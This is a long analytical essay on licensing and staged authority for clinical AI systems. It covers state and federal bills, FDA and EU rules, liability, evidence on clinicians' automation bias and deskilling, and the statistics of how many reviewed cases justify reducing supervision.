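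Any general rule that materially restricts what licensed systems may do needs a two-thirds vote, or six votes, from a nine-member advisory board. Only four members must be licensed clinicians, so even if all four and the public member wanted a new restriction, they would need one more vote. The director would also need substantial evidence of a risk to patients and would have to choose the least restrictive remedy. A rule that loosens supervision needs no such vote. Cicero presents this as protection against doctors guarding their own income. That concern is fair, since professions do sometimes use safety rules to exclude competitors, but the two-thirds rule would obstruct a well-founded restriction as much as a self-interested one.

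The American Legislative Exchange Council's (ALEC's) *Clinical AI Services Act* is almost identical to Cicero's current bill, with the same levels, deadlines and two-thirds vote. ALEC circulates model bills among state legislators. A member submitted this one as a draft, and it becomes official ALEC policy only if the council's board approves it. An earlier Cicero version, *The AI Medical Services Act*, set up an independent board with 11 members. Cicero's current version and ALEC's draft both give licensing decisions to the director, and the bill's board only advises, apart from its vote on restrictions.

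### Who answers for a mistake

The three designs would make different parties liable in the same case. Suppose software with an L2 licence renews the lisinopril under a doctor's supervision and the patient's potassium rises dangerously. Under the design by Bressman and colleagues, the doctor and her clinic would be liable. Under Cicero's bill, the company would owe the patient a duty of care even at L2, but its medical director wouldn't automatically be liable for what the software does.

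*From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, an article on misdiagnosis by generative AI, proposes that liability should shift away from the clinician as meaningful human review of a system decreases. It distinguishes meaningful review from purely formal review. A doctor who has ten minutes and the patient's record can review a prescription renewal properly. If her employer gives her five seconds per renewal, she is supervising only formally, and it would be unfair for her to bear all the liability. A court would then need evidence of her working conditions, such as how many cases she had to approve in an hour, as well as her signature.

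In October 2026, American healthcare provider groups asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

Making a developer liable for errors once its system is promoted to acting alone gives it a reason to wait until the system is good enough. But the same rule could tempt a developer to keep a supervisor who does almost nothing, because her signature would protect the company from liability. The test of meaningful review is meant to prevent this.

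### Is autonomy the only way to add capacity?

Bergman argues for licensing autonomous systems because there is a shortage of doctors. AI that assists clinicians can help each of them see more patients, but the gain is "capped by clinician supply" and may worsen burnout. He argues that only systems that handle a defined part of care with little or no supervision can really expand capacity.

The argument depends first on a shortage of doctors too large for AI assistance to cover. Empirical Health's *The government wants AI doctors*, a company blog post, cites an Association of American Medical Colleges projection that the United States will be short 13,500 to 86,000 physicians by 2036. Bergman says assistance can't close a gap of tens of thousands. But the country has roughly a million active physicians, so even 86,000 is under 9% of them, and an assistant that saved every doctor about 40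 minutes in an eight-hour day would free the equivalent amount of time. The national figure understates the problem in rural areas, where time saved by a doctor in Boston helps little unless she can use it to see rural patients by video.

The next premise, that supervision limits capacity, is true, and a rough calculation shows by how much. Doctronic's software escalated 28% of renewal requests to a doctor. The calculation assumes that an escalated request takes the doctor as long as an ordinary one, and that reviewing the software's work takes 60% as long, roughly the ratio in the g-AMIE study.

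| Supervision of the other 72% | Doctor's time per request, compared with no AI | Requests the same doctors can handle |
|---|---|---|
| Every case, before or after the decision | 0.28 + 0.72 × 0.6 = 0.71 | 1.4 times as many |
| Spot check of 5% | 0.28 + 0.72 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 3.3 times as many |
| None | 0.28 | 3.6 times as many |

Bergman is right that most of the gain comes from ending case-by-case review, but he goes too far in calling this the only way to expand capacity, since supervised software raises capacity by 40% in this example. Switching from prior approval to retrospective review of every case saves time for patients but not for doctors. Once a clinic relies on spot checks, dropping them adds very little capacity, because escalation has become the main limit.

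Autonomous systems also add useful capacity only if they are competent. Bergman says recent trials show that the core thinking in primary care overlaps with what AI does well. Emanuel has since gone further in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a JAMA article co-written with the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, among others. Its evidence, as described by Medical Economics, includes a Microsoft system that diagnosed 56 difficult cases correctly about four times as often as physicians did, although the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. It also includes a 2023 randomised trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days with a voice-based AI, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The trial is better evidence for autonomy because it measured results in patients,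 but it covered only one task.

In his article, Emanuel also disagrees with Wachter, his co-author on the licensing proposal. Wachter expects physicians who use AI to provide the best care, with AI alone as medicine's "economy class". Both support the licence, but they disagree about whether patients who see an unsupervised system would get second-best care.

Finally, the new capacity has to reach people who lack care. This is difficult in Bergman's rural clinic, because clinicians must review the system's cases during its supervised period and later take the cases it escalates. A clinic that has lost its doctors can do neither without remote help. The system could earn its licence at a larger hospital first, as in Bressman's accredited centres, but Bergman has good reason to want local testing. Paid remote reviewers would solve much of this, but they would come from the same limited supply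 of doctors.

### What an exam and a licence leave out

Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) called Bressman's proposal a "clever thought experiment" in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, the editorial that accompanied his article. They liked the proposal's flexibility but thought it left critical details open. Regulators would still have to assess each model's potential for harm before use, so some central regulation would remain. They also considered liability a "thorny" question and doubted whether medical boards could acquire the necessary expertise in AI. Boards know how to judge doctors because most of their members are doctors, but nobody yet has comparable experience of judging clinical AI.

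The exam requirement in Bergman's design is the easiest part to criticise. Exam questions include the relevant facts, whereas in the coffee-grounds case in the g-AMIE study, the hard part was finding out that the patient had vomited blood at all. A good score also suggests other abilities in a human candidate, who has spent years on hospital wards, but a language model can get the same score without that experience and may have trained on very similar questions. Bergman's supervised period is meant to test what the exam can't, so the exam works better as a quick way to reject weak systems than as evidence that a strong one is safe.

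*Beyond the Exam*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, objects that test results, however good, can't show whether a system can be held accountable as a physician can. It also argues that some clinical decisions should stay under human authority however capable the AI becomes. Doctors have a reason to be careful because losing a licence can end their career, but software has no career to lose. Cicero's choice to license the company partly answers this, because a company can lose revenue. But if the company closes after a serious error, patients may have only its insurance and bond to claim against.

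The American Medical Association has moved closer to staged authority without endorsing a licence for AI. It has long said that AI's role is to support doctors. In a non-binding framework of 13 October 2026, it said that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance", according to Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. Abu Dhabi's health regulator published an AI Clinician Framework the same month. That framework ties a system's authority to evidence for each clinical activity and requires physician oversight at every level. WAM's *The Department of Health* (2026) reports that later standards will set the thresholds.

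### Bills in Congress and the states

The main federal bill is the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, H.R. 238. It would let AI qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs if the state concerned had authorised the system and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. The bill does not provide for a residency or a licensing board. Congress has not passed it, and it will lapse if it isn't enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

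In June 2026, two members of the House released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws on the development of AI models, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). A state licence for a clinical service might survive such a law because it regulates how a company uses a model on patients. Bergman similarly criticises the White House's voluntary reviews of powerful models because they examine the model, whereas he says the clinical risk arises where someone deploys it.

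States are considering more than 250 bills that affect health AI, and the bills take different approaches. A bill in the Iowa Legislature uses Cicero's licence category and the independent board from its earlier version. A bill introduced in New York treats clinical AI like an unlicensed doctor and could make even basic medical guidance illegal, according to *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026), a Los Angeles Times opinion piece by a doctor who works for an AI company. Texas has enacted a narrower rule. According to the American Medical Association's summary, clinicians who use AI must stay within the scope of their own licence and review all records created with AI.

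### The FDA and software that prescribes

A state can waive its own licensing law, as Utah did, but it can't waive federal law on medical devices. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate. Some experts think it now falls under the FDA's authority, and the executives would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission, according to AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Cicero's Class A licence depends on the same claim, that an autonomous AI service is medical practice. The bill also permits nothing that federal law expressly prohibits, so a Class A company would have little protection if the FDA decided that its software was an unapproved device.

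The FDA has not settled the question. Its January 2026 guidance on decision support leaves some software unregulated if a doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendation. Software that prescribes without a doctor can't use that exemption. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering evaluating these devices in a way similar to physician credentialing. The evaluation would grade devices by their autonomy and the harm a wrong output could cause, with prescribing as an example of fully autonomous action.

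The possible tests described in National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* (2026) resemble the early stages of staged authority. They include running a device on past patient data, using it in shadow mode and having clinicians review its output. The FDA is also asking whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. Demotion would then matter more, because regulators would discover more of the faults after patients had started using the device.

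The paper imposes no requirements. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) quotes the director of the FDA's digital health centre as saying the goal is "formal policy guidance". *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds of comments. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts doubt the agency has authority over devices that do a doctor's work.

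The FDA has cleared at least one system that changes medication within limits. UpDoc (2026) announced in June that its device, which uses language models to talk to patients, can adjust insulin within parameters that a physician has approved in advance. The physician doesn't have to approve each change. The company calls it the first cleared device of its kind. This modest form of autonomy needs no new kind of licence, and it would suit many repeat prescriptions better than a general permission to practise.

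### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, which Cao and colleagues cite as requiring human oversight of high-risk AI, takes a different approach from licensing. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is generally high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale. Under Article 14, the maker of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it.

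The duty does not yet apply to medical devices. The EU postponed its high-risk rules in July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices, 2 August 2028.

Under Article 14, oversight should match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and a person doesn't generally have to approve each decision. A hospital could therefore argue that spot checks are enough for software that clears normal chest X-rays, but that argument would be much harder to make for software that starts a new drug.

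## Whether supervising clinicians catch an AI system's mistakes

Prior approval, retrospective review and spot checks all depend on a clinician noticing when the AI is wrong. Researchers can test this by planting mistakes in an AI's advice and counting how many the clinicians correct. In several of these experiments, clinicians did much worse when the advice was wrong, and experience only partly protected them.

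### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to judge AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual references. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

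Physicians who got error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who got the flawed set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The flawed set had errors in only half of the cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the others, the gap on the cases with errors was about 28 points. Using ChatGPT was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group consulted it.

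The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice. It also can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. A system that was wrong in half of its cases would not reach a clinic, and that high error rate could have led physicians to catch either more or fewer mistakes than they would in practice. Physicians who notice one error may become suspicious of the rest, whereas a doctor who has just approved 200 sensible renewals has little reason to expect the next one to be bad.

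### Radiologists who trusted a good record

Dratsch and colleagues deliberately built up that kind of trust in an experiment on mammograms. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, with suggested grades that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system look reliable, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

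| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. This is worrying for staged authority because reviewers in a supervised first stage also see a long run of good decisions. If that run makes them less careful, they will be least careful when the system's record looks good enough to give it more authority.

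A study published in Radiology in July 2026 recorded where radiologists looked as they read 60 mammograms. The AI missed a cancer in 14 of these and raised a false alarm in 14 others (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). When the AI missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, or from about ten of the 14 cancers to five or six (AuntMinnie, *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*). They missed more cancers partly because they looked at those images less often and for less time.

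When software such as DERM wrongly clears a patient, a second reader is supposed to catch the error. But a reviewer who sees the word "benign" first may search the picture less thoroughly than one who sees only the picture.

AI can still improve radiologists' overall results. A week later, *Radiology* published another study in which AI help raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards the level of breast specialists, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* The two findings are compatible because, if the AI is usually right, radiologists who follow it will find more cancers overall but miss more of the ones it misses. A supervisor's job, however, is to catch the AI's mistakes.

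### Explanations and citations

The FDA's exemption for decision support relies on the idea that reviewers are helped by seeing a system's reasons, but the evidence for this is discouraging. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

Citations may make wrong advice more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions unaided and then gave a final answer with a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, physicians kept their correct answer 92% of the time if none of the model's cited sources supported its answer, and only 35% of the time if at least one appeared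 to.

The researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the questions with plausible support for a wrong answer may have been harder. Still, a careful reviewer would check a citation. Supporting sources did help the physicians when the model was right. They corrected their own mistakes 77% of the time with those sources and 34% of the time without them.

Reviewers also defer more to an AI when its answer is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. That is consistent with the g-AMIE study, where overseers reliably corrected misquotations of patients but seldom improved a diagnosis.

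*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in routine care that found no sign that doctors were copying the AI. The trial compared notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help with notes by doctors who didn't. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly between the groups. Doctors treating real patients may think more independently than volunteers working on written cases. But the researchers planted no errors, and the notes would also look alike if the doctors had ignored the chatbot.

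### AI alone, doctors alone and both together

A supervisor can also do harm by overruling correct advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomised doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine to work through complex written cases with GPT-4 or with conventional resources only. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the doctors' diagnostic reasoning. GPT-4 alone scored higher than both groups, so the doctors who had access to it did not make full use of its better answers.

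*AI Consilium* describes two later trials with better results for the doctors. In one, which tested decisions about treatment and care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it but took longer. In the other, by Everett and colleagues in 2026, doctors improved whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. Doctors working with the AI did not clearly beat the AI alone in either trial.

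Adding a reviewer may not reduce errors, because reviewers can also overrule correct decisions. Suppose a system is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer who corrects 40 of the 100 errors but wrongly overrules 5% of the correct decisions creates 45 new errors, leaving five more than before. The more accurate the system is, the smaller the share of correct decisions a reviewer can overrule without doing net harm. If the system is right in 990 cases, even a reviewer who catches all ten errors does net harm if she overrules more than about 1% of the correct decisions.

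The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but some are worse than others. Review makes most sense where an unnecessary objection does little harm and a missed error is dangerous, as with DERM's discharges. Written test cases also leave out much of what a doctor learns from seeing the patient, so the trials probably understate what doctors can add.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

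Supervision also requires doctors who could do the work themselves. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested whether regular use of AI affects how well doctors work without it. Four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, and used it on some days but not others as part of a larger trial. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after.

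Their main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had practised for an average of 27.6 years. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and that over-reliance on AI may explain part of it.

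The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. They were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, although more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything, and they had no record of how long the doctors spent examining the bowel. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the drop.

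The results add to the doubt. On days with the software on, the detection rate was 25.3%, still below the rate before anyone had used it. A change in the patients would easily explain this, but doctors who had come to rely on the software might also search less carefully while it was running. Much of the fall came from the five female doctors, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

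Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused without the software. If so, their ability might return quickly, but a lapse in attention is just as bad for the patient being examined.

The finding matters for staged authority because it concerns the clinicians who would supervise the system. A spot check is useful only if the reviewer can judge the case without relying on the system. Escalation sends clinicians the hardest cases after the software has taken over the easy ones they used to practise on, and demoting the system may require them to take back all the work at short notice. Regular AI-free days may not be enough to keep doctors in practice, since the Polish doctors already had such days. A new doctor who has never worked without the software might never have developed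 independent skill.

### The AI that checks the clinician in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya, reversed the roles by having clinicians make the decisions and a tool called AI Consult look for mistakes. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues studied the tool in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) with OpenAI, which funded the work and took part in the analysis.

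Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. As an officer fills in the electronic record, GPT-4o reads each completed section and returns a colour. Green means no concerns, yellow offers advice that the officer can open or ignore, and red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge. The officer can then change the decision or keep it.

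Penda in effect randomised its clinicians within each of 15 clinics, giving 57 of them the tool and leaving 49 without it. The study covered 39,849 visits in early 2025. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made fewer errors of every kind:

- 32% fewer in taking the history
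- 10% fewer in ordering tests
- 16% fewer in diagnosis
- 13% fewer in treatment

By these figures, the tool prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits. But the raters saw only the written notes, and AI Consult encourages clinicians to write more. Some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore reflect fuller notes rather than better questions.

Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of the patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda reached only about 40% of patients for this follow-up.

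A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured patient outcomes more carefully. It enrolled 9,691 patients under 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported the 23% as a decrease in treatment failures, although the raw rate was slightly higher with the tool. One of the trial's co-authors told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

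### When clinicians ignore good warnings

Clinicians often disregarded AI Consult. In the first month of the 2025 study, officers who could see the red warnings left them unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as colleagues for whom the tool ran in shadow mode. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the officers and showed each officer how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the shadow-mode group. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% before the coaching and 13% afterwards.

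Agweyu and colleagues used no extra incentives in their trial. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the trial and judged 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed 195 of the 1,000, partly followed 573 and ignored 232. The panel thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 716 cases.

Timing may partly explain why the mammogram readers accepted too much of the AI's advice and the Kenyan officers accepted too little. The radiologists saw a suggested grade before they had settled on their own, whereas the officers had already made a decision when the warning appeared. In early testing, Penda found that officers felt awkward changing course if the warning came after they had explained the plan to the patient. People may tend to keep whichever answer came first. That would favour the AI under prior approval, and still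 more under retrospective review, where the patient may already have the tablets.

The Kenyan arrangement may also do less harm to clinicians' skills. Over the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers who could see its responses, but not among those who couldn't. The first group seems to have learned to avoid the mistakes, perhaps because they had to attempt each decision before getting feedback. The study was too short to show whether the improvement would last without the tool.

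### Blame without control

These experiments support an objection to having a human supervisor at all. A reviewer who sees hundreds of finished decisions a day, most of them right, can't realistically find all the wrong ones. If her signature makes her responsible anyway, she is unfairly blamed for errors she had little control over. The company and the clinic then have less reason to fix the software or give her more time.

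Suppose a doctor approves 300 prescription renewals a day and 2% of them are faulty. If she catches half of the faulty ones, three still go out every day, or about 660 in a working year of 220 days. Nobody could call her careless for missing any particular one, but her signature would still be on it if it harmed a patient.

The objection is strongest where review is only a formality, and weaker against supervision in general. A reviewer who catches half of the errors still spares many patients harm, and the clinic can change her working conditions. Whoever controls those conditions, by setting the number of cases per hour and choosing the software, should be responsible for the errors a careful reviewer would miss.

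### Making review work better

Asking reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the AI's answer should make them less likely to anchor on it. Everett and colleagues tested something close to this, and the doctors did better than with conventional resources, but so did those who saw the AI's opinion first. Many physicians who had recorded a correct answer still gave it up when the model's wrong answer came with a supporting citation. The method leaves a record of what reviewers thought beforehand, so a clinic can see how often the AI changed their minds for the worse. It takes a lot of time, because reviewers have to do the work the software was meant to save them.

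Another tested remedy is a warning about individual cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. In three cases, the advice contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light with a score. The score was the average of ratings by three language models from different families. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

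That is a useful gain, but planted errors may be unusually easy for other models to detect, because a model that knows the right answer can spot them. If all the models lack the same knowledge, the light could be green for a dangerous recommendation. The trial also tested both cues together, so we can't tell which one helped.

Clinics could also plant errors in routine work. Suppose the software mixes 50 known errors into 5,000 prescription renewals and the doctor rejects 30 of the planted errors. Her detection rate is about 60%. If she also correctly rejects 90 of the software's real errors, there were probably about 150, and she missed about 60. An agreement rate alone wouldn't reveal those 60. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, and the software would have to cancel them before they reached a pharmacy. The trials described here show that measuring reviewers with planted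 errors is practical, but they didn't test whether regular planting makes reviewers more alert.

These trials also did not test a limit on workload by giving reviewers different numbers of cases, but the 2025 Kenyan study indirectly supports setting one. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. The extra time went mainly to visits in which the tool responded many times, and those visits also had the largest reductions in treatment errors. Clinics that rely on review to catch errors will probably need to allow extra time for it.

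Independent reviewers would remove the conflict of interest that arises when a company's own doctors check its software, as Doctronic's do, but they could still disagree about what counts as an error. When two physicians on Korom and colleagues' panel rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only fair, between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, even though they had training and worked examples. If a clinic relies on a single outside reviewer, the error rate it gets may therefore depend on whom it hires. It could have two reviewers judge each sampled case separately and send disagreements to a third, but that would take at least twice as much of the doctors' time.

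## What must be shown before a system moves up a stage, and what moves it back

Most of the regimes described so far use reviewers' verdicts to decide when a system needs less review, even though reviewers miss some errors and disagree about others. The regimes differ in how many verdicts they require, who gives them and what happens if results get worse.

| System | Scope | Cases before promotion | Criterion | Who judges the cases | Who approves | What triggers demotion |
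|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | One eye disease in adults with diabetes | One trial with 900 participants | Targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity | Independent reading centre | FDA | General FDA powers, such as recall |
| DERM in the NHS | Discharge of benign lesions | A number each site agrees | "Local confidence" | Reviewing dermatologists | The hospital | NICE can withdraw its guidance if the company doesn't gather evidence |
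| Doctronic | Renewal of about 190 drugs | 250 prescriptions in each drug group, then 1,000 patients | "Consistent safety", no figure | The company's doctors | Utah's AI office | Unmet obligations can end the agreement |
| Legion Health | Renewal of some psychiatric drugs | 250 requests, then 1,000 | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% | Licensed physicians | Not stated in the state's summary | Not stated in the state's summary |
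| Nolla Health | Eight acne drugs, new or renewed | 100 patients, then 400 | At least 95% agreement, no missed hard stops | Two independent doctors | Utah's AI office | Severe adverse event, data breach or critical failure |
| Cicero's model bill | Any service the state approves | No fixed number | At least human performance | Licensing director, using company data | Licensing director | The director may suspend the licence if results worsen |

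The retinal software had to match a reference standard before any clinic relied on it. Utah tests whether doctors agree with the software, which is a weaker test. Utah's requirements also don't get stricter as a system's scope grows, since Doctronic has the longest drug list and no published pass mark.

The Utah Department of Commerce told the state's licensing board only that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before doctors stop approving renewals in advance. That wording lets officials consider how dangerous each disagreement between Doctronic and a doctor was, which they couldn't judge from a percentage alone. But outsiders can't tell beforehand what result would be too poor.

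### What 100 cases can show

Suppose doctors agree with 95 of Nolla's first 100 prescriptions, the lowest passing result. The 95% confidence interval for the true agreement rate (the rate over a very large number of similar patients) runs from about 89% to 98%, so doctors might object to anywhere from one in 50 to one in nine of its later prescriptions.

With so few cases, luck decides many promotions. Software with a true agreement rate of 92% would pass about 18% of the time, and software with a true rate of 96% would fail about 21% of the time. If the state kept the same pass mark but required 1,000 cases, the weaker software would almost never pass, and the better software would fail only about 5% of the time.

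Legion's rules are firmer. If its system barely passes the first phase, with 246 agreements in 250, the confidence interval for agreement is 96% to 99.4%. If it also barely passes the second, with 991 in 1,000, the interval narrows to between 98.3% and 99.5%.

A regulator could instead require the lower end of the interval to be above the pass mark. With a pass mark of 95%, a company would need 100 agreements out of 100, or 245 out of 250. Companies would have a reason to collect more cases, because a larger sample allows a few disagreements.

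### Rare and severe harms

Agreement rates mostly measure common, minor disputes. For rare and severe errors, a regulator needs to know how high the error rate could be even though reviewers have seen no such errors. If each decision has a probability p of being seriously harmful, the chance of seeing no seriously harmful decisions in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, which statisticians use as the upper bound on p.

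If 100 cases produce no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. With 500 harm-free cases, the number of patients in Nolla's first two phases, that upper limit falls to 0.6%. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes 30,000 cases with no serious harm. No Utah pilot requires close to that many cases before spot checks begin.

A pilot can't prove that rare disasters won't happen, but the state can limit the harm they would do by restricting the pilot to drugs whose effects are mild or easy to reverse. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy similarly says it is less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would do great harm or be hard to undo.

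The 3/n rule also depends on what the pilot counts. Under prior approval, the useful count is the number of software recommendations that would have caused serious harm if no doctor had intervened. If reviewers mistake half of those for good recommendations, the upper bound doubles to about 6/n.

In Doctronic's second phase, the number of renewals doctors review affects how confidently a low rate of dangerous renewals can be established. Doctronic's agreement requires doctors to check every renewal, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes this phase as a check of 10% of cases. If doctors checked 1,000 renewals and found none dangerous, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous renewals would be 0.3%, compared with 3% if they checked only 100 of them and found none dangerous.

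Once spot checks begin, doctors are likely to miss a rare problem for some time. If the software makes three harmful decisions in a month and doctors check a random 10% of all decisions, the chance that they see at least one of the three is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. On average, the tenth harmful decision would be the first to appear in the sample, which would take more than three months at this rate.

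Reviewers can do better with the same number of checks if they choose some of the cases instead of picking them all at random. Suppose the software issues 1,000 renewals a month, 50 of them for drugs that prevent blood clots. Doctors could check all 50 and a random 50 of the rest. They would see every decision in the group where a mistake is most likely to cause a stroke or a bleed. They would still need the random checks, because the software couldn't identify a patient as high-risk if their spironolactone was missing from the record.

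### Small groups of patients

A good overall rate can hide poor performance in a small group. Suppose ten of Nolla's first 100 patients have dark skin, and the software makes the wrong choice for five of them and the right choice for everyone else. It passes with an overall agreement rate of 95%, even though it was wrong for half of the patients with dark skin.

Rare harms are also much harder to rule out in small groups. If none of 500 patients comes to serious harm, the upper bound on the rate of serious harm is about 0.6%, but if only 25 of them are over 80, the upper bound for that group is about 11%.

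A regulator could require enough cases from each important group before the system moves up, or keep a group under supervision while the rest move on. Doctronic's separate counts for each group of medicines follow the first approach, and NICE's requirement for professional review of people with black or brown skin follows the second. Both approaches slow promotion, especially for patients who are rare in the pilot. If the regulator divided patients into dozens of groups, most would never have enough cases, so it has to choose the groups in which a difference is medically plausible.

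The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in its status update on Doctronic that it had agreed with the company to collect core safety measures first and add effects on specific patient populations later. That may be sensible while there are few patients, but if "later" means the spot-check phase, the state will be looking for differences between groups when doctors check the fewest cases.

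### Agreement and correctness

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Doctronic's doctors didn't endorse 9% of recommended renewals because they wanted more information, such as a confirmatory lab result. The doctors thought they couldn't yet tell whether those renewals were wrong.

A second doctor then reviewed these disputed cases and usually thought the extra information unnecessary. The published rates imply that the second doctor accepted about six of every nine. The first doctor may have been too cautious, in which case the software was right, or the second doctor may have been too lenient. Only the missing blood test could show which.

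Fierce Healthcare mentions no second review of the renewals that the first doctor approved. That doctor would have approved 910 of 1,000 recommended renewals. If 2% of those approvals were mistakes, about 18 patients would have received a drug they shouldn't have, and the record would show that the doctor and the system agreed each time. A fair check would also send a sample of the approved cases to a second doctor.

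The software and the doctor can also make the same mistake because they see the same information. Doctronic's reviewers used what the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If the man on lisinopril forgot to mention spironolactone and the pharmacy record didn't show it, the software and the doctor would probably both approve the renewal, which would raise the agreement rate. Adding a third doctor who read the same file wouldn't help.

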